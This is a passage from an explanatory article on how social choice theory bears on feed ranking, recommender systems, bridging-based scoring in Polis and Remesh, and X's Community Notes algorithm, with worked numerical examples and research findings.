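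score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₖpₖ(u, i)

where p₁ might be the chance that the user likes the post and w₁ the value of a like. According to Social Media Today, a like had a weight of 0.5 in 2023, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. X has since rebuilt most of the system but still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. It published its working weights in August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code, counts about sixty predicted actions. A like still has a weight of 0.5, while a reply has 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234.

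This formula is an aggregation rule in which past likes and replies count indirectly as votes, because the models learn their probabilities from what users did with earlier posts. Suppose the models make the same predictions for each of a hundred users and correctly predict how many of them will take each action. Every user then gets the same ranking, and a post's total score across the hundred users is the number who take each action times that action's weight, summed over all actions.

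| What the hundred users do | Total, 2023 weights | Total, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 60 like a holiday photo | 30 | 30 |
| 4 reply angrily to a provocation | 54 | 20 |
| All 100 read an explanation for 20 seconds and click nothing | 0 | 8 |

Four angry people outvote sixty contented ones under the 2023 weights, while it would take seven under the 2026 weights. An intense minority can win under any rule that adds up strength of feeling, and sometimes that minority should win. But a reply is a poor measure of how much someone wants a post, because an angry reply counts as much as a grateful one.

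Negative weights give minorities even more power. A one per cent predicted chance of a report lowers a post's score by 2.34 points, more than four times what a like predicted with certainty would add. As JOPR points out, the weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will report the post, not the number of reports, so some X users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are rare, so the predicted chance is usually tiny, and the large weight partly makes up for that.

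Heavy users have more influence than others because they leave more data for the models to learn from. The rule still satisfies anonymity, since two users who swapped their histories would swap feeds, but it doesn't give each person one vote. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, recorded what 1,023 American users did on X over 24 hours. Together they viewed posts 31,536 times, but only 149 people produced all 961 likes, reposts and replies that the researchers could analyse.

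In 2023, the formula apparently left out how long a user paused over a post, so people who never click had almost no vote. Narayanan welcomed this, because rewarding pauses would promote posts that people can't help staring at. The August 2026 weights add 0.004 points for each second of predicted viewing time, so 125 seconds are worth as much as a like predicted with certainty. This gives people who never click a small vote, though they may not know they have it.

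Personalisation limits the damage shown in the table. A model that can tell users apart will predict replies mainly from the four angry people and others like them, so the provocation rises in their feeds rather than everyone's, though even they may not want it there.

X's models score each post without looking at the other candidates, so the raw scores satisfy IIA, just as totals of star ratings do. X then deliberately gives up IIA for variety. JOPR reports that an author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score. A post with 10 points would normally beat a rival with 8, but if its author has a stronger post in the pool, it drops to 6.25 and loses. The 2023 system also violated neutrality by multiplying the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four.

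The platform chooses the weights and changes them often. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), the weight for marking a post "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. Each such change can reorder feeds even if no user has changed their mind.

### Predicting one person's taste from other people's ratings

Collaborative filtering predicts what one person will like from the ratings of other people, usually those with similar tastes. Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000), in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, asked which prediction formulas could satisfy conditions like Arrow's. Suppose Ann has rated some films, and a system has to rank the ones she hasn't seen. They set out four conditions:

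- Universal domain: the system accepts any table of ratings and makes a prediction for every film that somebody has rated.
- Unanimity: if everyone else rates one unseen film above another, the system predicts that Ann will too.
- IIA: the predicted order of two unseen films depends only on other people's ratings of those two and on everyone's ratings of the films Ann has seen, which show who resembles her.
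- Scale invariance: the predicted order stays the same if any user's ratings are all multiplied by a positive number or shifted up or down.

If Ann has at least three films left to see, the only formulas that satisfy all four conditions copy one other user's preferences among those films. The system can use the films Ann has already rated to find her best match, or nearest neighbour. If that person hasn't rated some of the unseen films, the system uses a second person's ratings for them. The proof adapts Arrow's theorem, with the nearest neighbour as the dictator.

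Pennock and colleagues then weaken scale invariance. The ranking must still stay the same when each user's ratings shift up or down separately, but ratings can be stretched only by the same factor for everyone. The only kind of formula that then qualifies ranks films by a weighted average of other people's ratings, with no negative weights. Averaging assumes that a two-star gap means the same thing for everyone. Comparing people's gains and losses in this way also lets voting rules avoid Arrow's theorem. Early recommenders such as GroupLens and Ringo already used weighted averages, and this result gave their designers a justification they had lacked.

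The dictator is much less worrying here than in an election, because Ann's neighbour decides only Ann's list and other users have different neighbours. The problem with copying one person is that their ratings may be few and erratic. The unanimity condition is also less compelling than it is in politics. If Ann has consistently disliked what everyone else enjoyed, a film they all prefer may be a bad recommendation for her. GroupLens could predict this because it gave negative weights to people whose ratings ran opposite to the user's.

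IIA is the hardest condition to defend. Pennock and colleagues argue that if Ann hasn't rated *Waterworld*, other people's opinions of it should not affect whether she is expected to prefer *Ishtar* to *The Apartment*. They also argue that adding a new film should not change the order of the old ones. But a person's rating of a third film can reveal how they use the rating scale.

Suppose Ben and Cara match Ann's tastes equally well but disagree about films J and K. Ben uses all five stars and rates J two stars above K. Cara rates K one star above J, and has given every film three or four stars except L, which got one. If the system rescales each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, Ben's preference for J counts as 1/2 and Cara's preference for K counts as 1/3, so J ranks first. If Cara had given L three stars, her ratings would have spanned only one star and her preference would have counted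 as 1, putting K first. This violates IIA, because the order of J and K depends on Cara's rating of L, a film Ann hasn't seen. Yet the rescaling uses real information about Cara, who rarely separates two films by a whole star.

Matrix factorisation, a later method, violates IIA for the same reason. It uses the whole table of ratings to fit a few numbers to each user and each film, so any rating can change those numbers and affect predictions about other films.

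Unlike an election, a recommender can also be tested by hiding some of Ann's ratings and checking whether the system predicts them. Pennock and colleagues accept that commercial designers care more about accuracy than axioms, but argue that researchers disagree about how to measure accuracy and that any test covers only some cases, while a theorem covers all of them. This argument is weaker for a film site than for a constitution, because the site can expect tomorrow's ratings to look much like today's. Unanimity, IIA and scale invariance are better treated as properties a designer may trade for accuracy. Later axiomatic work found similar limits. *Trust-based recommendation systems* sets out five desirable axioms for systems that use opinions from a network of trusted people and proves that no system satisfies all five.

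### Merging rankings instead of adding scores

Rankings can be combined without the common scale that a weighted sum needs, which is useful when the "voters" are computer programs whose scores can't be compared. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rank aggregation methods for the Web* (2001), studied how to merge the results of several search engines. They treated each engine's list as a ballot and favoured Kemeny's rule for combining them. An election has many voters and few candidates, but this problem had a handful of engines and hundreds of pages.

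They also proved that finding Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard, even with only four lists, so a method that was fast for every input would also give fast solutions to a huge family of other famously difficult problems. The difficulty comes from cycles, because the program must choose which majorities to overrule. When many cycles overlap, a choice that overrules few voters in one may lead to overruling many in another, so the program can't settle them one at a time. In practice, the difficulty depends largely on how far the voters agree. Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms for Kemeny's rule and recommended different ones for strong, weak and absent consensus.

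Dwork and colleagues proposed a fast repair called local Kemenization. It starts with any merged ranking and moves a page past the one above it whenever most of the lists that contain both rank them in the opposite order. The result may differ from Kemeny's ranking. But if the pages fall into two groups, and most lists rank every page in the first group above every page in the second, both rankings put the whole first group on top.

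Dwork and colleagues therefore expected the method to resist spam, which they defined as pages ranked higher than they deserve. If fewer than half of the engines rank a spam page above good pages, the majority still ranks the good pages higher, so the spam page sinks to the bottom of the combined ranking. A Borda count lacks this protection because one very high placing can make up for several poor ones. The argument assumes that most engines agree with most human judges about each pair of pages. Dwork and colleagues concede that no way of combining the rankings will help if most of the engines rank a spam page too high.

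They tested the idea with 38 queries on seven search engines, using the top 100 results from each. On a scale where 0 means complete agreement with the engines' lists, Borda's merged rankings scored 0.221 and a method related to Copeland's rule scored 0.105. Local Kemenization typically improved a ranking by a further 1 to 3 per cent. The evidence on spam is only anecdotal. In one case, a site that one engine ranked first for "organic vegetables" fell to 77th and 93rd in two merged lists. About two-thirds of the pages in an average search appeared in only one engine's list, so there was less for a majority to decide than the theory suggests.

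### When a group has to share one choice

Three friends are choosing a film to watch together. They rate the first film 5, 5 and 1, and the second 3, 3 and 3. Averaging picks the first, by 3.67 to 3. A rule called least misery scores each film by its lowest rating, so it picks the second, by 3 to 1.

Averaging lets two friends' high ratings outweigh the third's low one. Least misery prevents this, but in a large group it can let one person override everyone else. If 99 people rate a film 5 and one person rates it 2, least misery rejects it for a film that all hundred rate 3. Least misery also depends heavily on what each person means by a low rating. A designer could compromise by excluding any film that somebody rates below 2, then averaging the ratings of the rest. That picks the second film for the three friends and the popular film for the hundred.

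The order of the calculation also affects the result. A service can predict each person's ratings and then combine them, or it can first merge everyone's tastes into one profile and recommend films to that imaginary person. Suppose one friend rates horror 5 and romance 1, and another does the opposite. Their merged profile gives both genres a 3, as if it described someone who would be fairly content with either. Least misery can no longer protect either friend, because the merged profile doesn't include their ratings of 1.

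A feed that ranks by engagement works like averaging and sets no limit on how badly a post may serve any one person who sees it. For a personalised feed, the more pressing question is whether the signals it adds up measure what each user wants at all.

### What users engage with and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom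 people choose to follow.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied among the chronological tweets.

| Engagement ranking compared with chronological order | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility in political tweets towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
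| Reader's feelings about those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for judging the rule. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. Yet users barely preferred the engagement ranking's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. More time on the site was therefore not good evidence that the ranking had chosen what users wanted.

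Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets, about twenty in all, by whether the user had said they wanted to see them. A "yes" scored 1, indifference 0 and a "no" −1, and the top ten formed a new feed. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users' stated preferences may therefore favour a more comfortable feed rather than a fairer one.

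Because there were only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers at first broke the ties at random. When they broke them in favour of less hostile tweets instead, hostility towards opponents fell sharply without any increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

The study has important limits. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, its pool of twenty tweets was tiny, and a single snapshot can't show lasting effects. A 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

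Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap in September and October 2024, using a different measure. They asked 715 X users about their basic values, such as caring, tradition or achievement, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the ranking promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

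Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well. The posts they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because they were arguing with what they read. Only 6.8 per cent of the recorded actions were replies, but if all the others had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the points under the 2023 weights and about 42 per cent under those of August 2026. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with a post, the models come to predict that they will reply to such posts, and the feed shows them more. Testing this would require an experiment that changes the weight on replies, which they have not run.

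### Letting users set the weights

If a platform's weights suit its users badly, it could let them choose their own. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that lets users weight 19 values from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. A language model labels the values that each post expresses, and the user decides how strongly to promote or demote each value. The score is still a weighted sum, but the signals describe the post instead of predicting a reaction to it.

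In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, researchers re-ranked people's own X feeds and asked them to tell the new version from the original without labels. The first experiment took the weights for the re-ranking from a questionnaire about values, and the second gave people controls to adjust them directly. Participants could recognise the feed that matched their values, though this became harder as they combined more values. The new rankings had little in common with the old. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau was 0.06, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. About 53 per cent of pairs of posts kept their order, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random shuffling.

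People can recognise a feed without being better off with it, so a longer trial would have to show whether they keep using such controls and are glad they did. Milli and colleagues' re-ranking also suggests that some people would use the controls to see less of their opponents. Still, with personal weights, the platform no longer has to decide how many likes a reply is worth to everybody. These weights don't help with anything that users have to share, such as a public label on a post.

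### Users who act together

Some users already try to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with a post, or avoided doing so, to influence somebody else's feed. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to boost books by marginalised authors because they believe the platform suppresses them.

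Fedorova and colleagues show mathematically when a recommender can overlook a small group with unusual tastes. Their model assumes a recommender that, like matrix factorisation, summarises a table of ratings with a few patterns and discards the weaker ones. Suppose 90 readers each like the same ten popular books, and ten other readers each like the same ten niche books. A pattern's strength is the square root of the product of its reader and book counts, which is 30 for the popular books and 10 for the niche ones. A system that keeps only one pattern will recommend popular books to everybody. A minority that engages intensely can outweigh the majority when a feed adds up engagement, but a small minority with unusual tastes can disappear from the predictions that the feed adds up.

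If enough of the 90 mainstream readers also engage with a niche book, they can strengthen the niche pattern until the system keeps it. The ten niche readers then get books they want, and the others lose nothing. The boost has to be large enough to register but not so large that the system classifies the helpers as niche readers. The platform can also gain accuracy and total engagement, even though the users may see their actions as a protest against it.

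Fedorova and colleagues also simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it after 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked popular books had each added a niche book and up to seven older books by niche authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of mainstream readers, so the simulation shows only that this kind of campaign can work.

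The same technique would work for a crowd promoting a smear. A total of likes and replies doesn't show whether they came from one organised group or from people who rarely agree. To distinguish the two, a system has to take into account who gave them.

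## How can a system measure agreement between people who usually disagree?

Suppose 60 of a site's 100 users belong to one political camp and 40 to another, and each camp likes whatever its own members post. If the site ranks posts by total likes, posts from the larger camp will always rank above posts from the smaller one, however many votes the site holds. They will also rank above a post liked by 30 people in one camp and 25 in the other.

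Bridging means scoring an item by its support among people who usually disagree. Ovadya (2022) proposed it in *Bridging-Based Ranking* as an alternative to ranking by engagement, mainly because of the incentives that ranking creates for people who write posts. Politicians and journalists can turn attention into money and power, so a feed that gives divisive posts more attention rewards them for being divisive. Ovadya doubts that letting users choose their own feeds would do much to change this, and points out that a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most.

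Bridging means looking for posts that both sides already approve of. It differs from showing people more posts from the other side, which a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues found can increase polarisation. The idea is older than Ovadya's report. *Bridging Systems*, which Ovadya wrote with Luke Thorburn, describes YourView, a site that ran before Australia's 2013 election. YourView gave participants a credibility score that rose when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments, and support from credible opponents counted for more.

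### How Polis and Remesh find common ground

Polis is open-source software for large public discussions. Its developers started work on it in 2012, and people have since used it in thousands of conversations linked to policy-making, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). In Taiwan, for example, it helped citizens discuss how to regulate Uber. An organiser poses a question, and participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software processes the votes:

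1. It makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" is 1, a "disagree" is −1 and a "pass" is 0.
2. It removes anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, then fills each remaining gap with the average of the votes that the statement did receive.
3. It reduces the table to a flat map using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which participants differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
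4. It sorts participants into groups of near neighbours, using a standard method called k-means clustering. It tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that separates people best.
5. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies these shares together. The product is the statement's score.

Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who have voted little towards the middle of the map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. For someone who has voted on 10 of 40 statements, this doubles the distance.

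Polis estimates a group's approval rate by adding one to its "agree" votes and two to its total votes, then dividing the first number by the second. A group with 8 "agree" votes out of 10 has an estimated approval rate of 75 per cent, and a group that hasn't voted yet has 50 per cent.

Multiplying the rates gives small groups a lot of power. Suppose Polis has found groups of 45, 45 and 10 people. A statement approved by 75 per cent of each group scores 0.42. A statement approved by 95 per cent of each large group but only 10 per cent of the small one scores 0.09, although more people approve it overall. This is deliberate. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, describes the score as a way to counter the "tyranny of the majority" and notes that one small group, if united, can keep a statement from scoring highly.

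Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, usually works with groups that the organisers choose in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. It scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least (Blair, de Raaij et al., *The Structure of Bridging*, 2026). This is the least-misery rule from group recommendation, applied to whole groups instead of individuals.

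The two platforms violate different axioms. Remesh satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because its ranking of two statements depends only on the votes on those two. But it violates anonymity, since swapping an Israeli's ballot with a Palestinian's can change the result. Polis satisfies anonymity because it forms its groups from the votes alone, regardless of who cast them. But it violates IIA, because votes on a third statement can move people into different groups.

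### Equal rates or equal numbers

The two scores can also give different results when the groups are the same. Blair and colleagues consider 100 people split into groups of 70 and 30, and a statement that 60 of them approve.

| Approvals from the 70 and the 30 | Approval rates | Lowest rate (Remesh) | Product of rates (Polis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 0 | 86% and 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 42 and 18 | 60% and 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
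| 30 and 30 | 43% and 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Total support can't distinguish these cases. Remesh's score is highest when both groups approve at the same rate, because any difference would push one rate below 60 per cent. Polis's score is highest when each group supplies the same number of approvals, because the product of the rates is the share of all cross-group pairs in which both people approve. Thirty approvals from each group give 30 × 30 = 900 of the 2,100 possible pairs, a score of 0.43, while 42 from one group and 18 from the other give 756 pairs, a score of 0.36.

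Blair and colleagues call these two ideals proportionality and connectivity. Proportionality seems better suited to a peace proposal that both groups would have to live with, since 40 of the 70 people in the larger group do not approve the statement that Polis prefers. Connectivity makes more sense for finding a statement that gives many people something in common with an opponent.

### Scoring a statement across every division

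Both platforms rely on a single way of dividing people, which may miss a division that matters. For example, 80 residents might vote on five statements about their town. Half are on the political left and half on the right, and each side is split evenly between the town centre and the suburbs, which makes four blocks of 20. Everyone on the left and no one on the right approves two statements about taxes. Everyone in the town centre and no one in the suburbs approves two statements about traffic. Ten people in each block approve the fifth statement, about library hours, so every statement has 40 approvals.

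If a system divides these residents into left and right, half of each side approves the traffic statements and half approves the library statement, so the scores are equal even though nobody in the suburbs supports the traffic statements. Polis could detect both divisions, because its map has two dimensions and it allows up to five groups. But a third division that cuts across these two, say between owners and renters, would create eight blocks, which is more than Polis allows.

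Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, notes that research on such platforms has almost never asked which algorithms they should use. Blair and colleagues' answer is to let every statement define its own division, between the people who approve it and the people who don't. They score a statement across each of these divisions in turn and take the average. They prove that a score has this form if and only if it satisfies three axioms:

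- Additivity: if the statements come in two batches, a statement's score against all of them is the average of its scores against each batch, weighted by batch size.
- Anonymity, as in May's theorem.
- Homogeneity: copying every voter the same number of times changes nothing.

The proof first uses additivity to break the score into separate comparisons, each with one other statement. Anonymity then means that each comparison can depend only on how many people approve both statements, only the first, only the second, or neither. Finally, homogeneity turns those four counts into shares of the population.

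Additivity is the most restrictive of the three. It rules out Polis's method, which uses votes on all the statements at once to draw its groups. It also has a drawback, because ten nearly identical statements about parking make the division over parking count ten times.

The axioms leave open how to score a statement across one division. Blair and colleagues propose two answers, one for each ideal. Their version of connectivity is called pairwise disagreement. Suppose a share w of the voters approves some other statement, and the statement being scored has approval rate a₁ among those people and a₂ among everyone else. Its score across that division is

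4 × a₁w × a₂(1 − w)

where a₁w and a₂(1 − w) are the shares of all voters who approve the statement and stand on each side of the division. The 4 makes the highest possible score 1.

In the town, each traffic statement scores 0.25 across both tax divisions and the library division. It scores 0 across the other traffic division, because all its approvers are on the same side of that division. Any statement also scores 0 across the division it creates itself.

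| Statement | Product of left and right approval rates | Pairwise disagreement, averaged over five divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Either tax statement | 0 | 0.15 |
| Either traffic statement | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Library hours | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A statement's score is the total disagreement among all pairs of people who approve it, multiplied by a constant that depends on the number of voters. A pair's disagreement is the share of all statements on which the two people voted differently. Popularity strongly affects the score, because doubling the number of approvers quadruples the number of pairs. A variant divides the score by the approval rate so that, if approvers disagree with one another as much as before, doubling their number only doubles the score.

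Pairwise disagreement does not depend on how the people who do not approve are spread across the groups. A statement with 30 approvals from each of two groups scores 0.36 whether the groups have 70 and 30 members or 50 each. Polis's product is 0.43 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, so a statement scores higher when all the opposition comes from one group. One could argue that it should score lower, because a large, united opposition most deserves a veto. Blair and colleagues found no decisive argument either way and chose a score that treats the two cases equally.

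For proportionality, they propose a family of averages called p-means:

(w·a₁ᵖ + (1 − w)·a₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

The designer chooses p, which can be any number up to 1, with special definitions at zero and at minus infinity. At p = 1 the formula gives the overall approval rate, regardless of which group the approvers belong to. As p falls, the group with the lower approval rate matters more, until at minus infinity only that group counts, as in Remesh. For the groups of 70 and 30, if 60 per cent of each group approves, the score is 0.60 for every p. If 30 people from each group approve, the score is 0.60 at p = 1, 0.55 at p = 0, 0.52 at p = −1 and 0.43 at minus infinity.

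### Tests on French elections and Polis data

Blair and colleagues compared Polis's score with pairwise disagreement and the p-mean, setting p to minus infinity. They used approval votes that researchers had collected from 2,597 people during France's 2002 presidential election and 2,836 people during the 2007 one.

In 2002, Lionel Jospin, whom 40 per cent of the voters approved, ranked first on pairwise disagreement. Jean-Pierre Chevènement ranked first on the other two scores. Only 30 per cent approved of him, but his supporters disagreed more with one another. Both results are defensible, since neither candidate led on both approval and disagreement among supporters.

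The 2007 result is harder to defend. Pairwise disagreement and the p-mean both ranked the centrist François Bayrou first, with 47 per cent approval. Polis's score ranked him 11th out of 12 and put Arlette Laguiller first, though her approvers were fewer and less varied. Bayrou was broadly acceptable to voters, but he scored badly because of how the clustering happened to divide them.

The researchers then hid some of the votes and checked how closely each method's new ranking matched its full-data ranking. When they hid votes at random, the rankings from the two new scores stayed close to the originals, while Polis's ranking became noticeably less stable once fewer than half the votes remained. They also imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show people, favouring those that are new, widely liked or useful for placing people on the map. When few votes remained under that procedure,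 Polis's ranking tended to run in the opposite direction to its full-data ranking. A typical Polis dataset contains only about 15 per cent of the possible votes.

This test may disadvantage Polis more than a real conversation would. The researchers' copy of Polis, like the original, removes anyone with fewer than seven votes. A voter who keeps 15 per cent of their votes on 12 candidates has only about two left, so the copy would remove almost everyone. In a conversation with 54 statements, the same percentage leaves each person with about eight votes.

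Blair and colleagues also prove that their estimates become accurate as the number of participants grows, but they acknowledge that the guarantee may require impractically many participants. For a conversation with 54 statements and 15.7 per cent of the votes, their formula for pairwise disagreement requires more than a billion participants to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The practical case for the new scores therefore depends on the experiments.

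### Does bridging favour bland statements?

A statement that everybody approves gets the top score under all of these methods, so "Our town should be a good place to live" would beat any real proposal. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that a bridging system might end up promoting cat videos on a social media feed.

Platitudes are less likely to win when the question is narrow. Blair and colleagues applied the three scores to a Polis conversation in which 339 people discussed Seattle's $15 minimum wage. The top statement by pairwise disagreement, with 72 per cent approval, was that the city had to do something about inequality and that the new wage was a good but imperfect start. The top statement by the p-mean was that no business should pay less than a livable wage (63 per cent), and by Polis's score it was a worry that customers would face higher prices and spend less (59 per cent). The first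 is cautious, but a city council could use all three. Organisers can also remove off-topic statements. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to the divisions that platitudes create, though this wouldn't stop a platitude from winning.

Clyde's deeper worry, in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (2022), is that people will soften what they say to win approval from both sides. Clyde asks whether climate campaigners should tone down alarming news and argues that a democracy sometimes needs extreme positions to move forward. Ovadya concedes that heavy-handed bridging could hamper activism and calls for research on how to distinguish constructive from destructive conflict. Ovadya also replies that no ranking is neutral, so it is fair to compare bridging with feeds that already reward division.

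That reply is a good argument against ranking by engagement, but it doesn't fully answer Clyde. These scores use only votes, so a true warning that one camp rejects scores as badly as a false one. Bridging is easier to justify when acceptance by both sides is part of the goal.

Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, argue that agreement between people who usually disagree can help identify good corrections to misinformation. Suppose one group tends to believe a false claim and another tends to doubt it. A reply that only the believers approve of probably repeats the error, while one that only the doubters approve of probably won't change any believer's mind. A reply that both groups approve of is likely to be both corrective and persuasive. X's Community Notes applies this idea to notes on misleading posts.

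### Who is left out, and who draws the groups?

A statement can unite two camps at the expense of a third group. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of people on the left and right who share a prejudice against a minority. Suppose two camps each have 100 people, including five members of the minority, and everyone except those ten approves a statement hostile to the minority. The approval rate is 95 per cent in both camps, so the statement scores 0.95 if the system takes the lower of the two rates and 0.90 if it multiplies them. If the system treated the ten minority members as a separate group, both scores would be close to zero.

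Remesh's organisers can create a group for a minority of ten people in 200 if they know it matters. Polis has to detect that minority from the votes, and ten people may not stand out on a map with at most five groups. If Polis detects them, they gain something close to a veto, but any other ten people who vote alike would gain the same power, including a group that coordinated its votes.

Averaging over many divisions removes most of this protection. Pairwise disagreement does not depend on who disapproves. Under the p-mean, a statement that only the ten approve would separate them from everyone else and reveal their opposition, but in a conversation with 50 statements, that division affects only a fiftieth of the final score. Ovadya and Thorburn conclude that a bridging system may need additional limits on the kinds of agreement it promotes.

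The choice of groups has political consequences even when software makes it. The Computational Democracy Project warns that Polis's score can vary significantly with the groups. Blair and colleagues re-clustered the participants in a conversation with 371 statements, using a method they designed to be as close to Polis's as possible, and about one in nine pairs of statements changed order. Their own method avoids clustering, but the people who write the statements decide which divisions count, and some write many more than others.

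Peng and Grimmelmann see an advantage in this kind of arrangement, because a platform that fixes its formula in advance has less power to take sides in a particular dispute. But the platform still chooses the formula. Ovadya suggests leaving that choice to a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that hears from experts before deciding, and accepts that the assembly might reject bridging.

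## How does Community Notes decide which notes to show?

Community Notes lets users of X write and rate short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them. A note appears publicly under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. X publishes the code and the ratings, so researchers can check how the system turns ratings into decisions. Meta adopted the algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

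### From draft to display

According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors need at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under its rules. At first, they can only rate other people's notes. An earlier version of the study, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), explains that they earn the right to write notes by raising their "rating impact", a score that increases when their ratings match a note's eventual status. Since July 2025, people have also been able to submit notes written by their own AI programs. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that human raters and the bridging algorithm still decide which of these notes appear.

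Suppose a post passes off an old photograph of a flood as today's news, and a contributor writes a note with a link to the original. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. They can also tick reasons for their rating. Every hour, the software refits a model to the ratings of all notes and labels this one "currently rated helpful", "currently rated not helpful" or "needs more ratings". If the label is "currently rated helpful", X holds the note back for 30 to 60 minutes and then shows it under the post. The label can change, and the note can disappear again, until the note is two weeks old, when the label becomes permanent.

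### Why Twitter dropped its first rule

The idea for Community Notes dates from the end of 2019, when X was still Twitter. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall that moderators and professional fact-checkers often took days to check a claim, could cover only a few posts and lacked many users' trust. A pilot called Birdwatch began in January 2021 with 500 people, who could see notes only on a separate website. A note qualified if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were helpful.

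The team thought a simple vote count would be too easy to manipulate, especially since the code and data were public. They tried several other methods, including variants of PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links that point to them. They chose bridging after comparing the methods on data from the pilot.

*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports a December 2021 survey in which Twitter users outside the pilot judged 38 notes. Democrats found the bridging algorithm's choices about three percentage points more helpful than those of simpler methods, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. The sample of notes was small, but the results suggest that the simpler methods had favoured notes that appealed more to Democrats. Twitter began showing notes to everyone in the United States in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December.

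### The model behind the score

Community Notes uses matrix factorisation, the method that many recommenders use to predict ratings. Its prediction of how rater u will rate note n is

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a global average that reflects how often raters find notes helpful. The rater intercept iᵤ is higher for lenient raters, and the note intercept iₙ is higher for notes that people like more than the other terms predict. The last term accounts for viewpoints by multiplying a rater factor fᵤ by a note factor fₙ, each a single positive or negative number. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

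Nobody tells the software which raters are on the left or the right. It finds all these numbers together, by looking for the ones that minimise

Σ(rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σiᵤ² + Σiₙ²) + 0.03 × (Σfᵤ² + Σfₙ²)

The first sum is the squared error over all the actual ratings, rᵤₙ. The other terms penalize large parameter values, which keeps the model from fitting a few ratings too closely. People who rate the same notes the same way end up with similar factors.

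Community Notes needs one decision for everybody, so it uses only the note intercept, the part of a note's score that the raters' viewpoints do not explain. A film site would use the whole prediction, since it recommends different films to different people. In effect, the intercept estimates how far above the global average a rater with no leaning would rate the note. A note is "helpful" at 0.40 or above and "not helpful" at −0.08 or below, and in between it needs more ratings. Wojcik and colleagues gave these thresholds in 2022, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same ones.

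### Two notes with opposite fates

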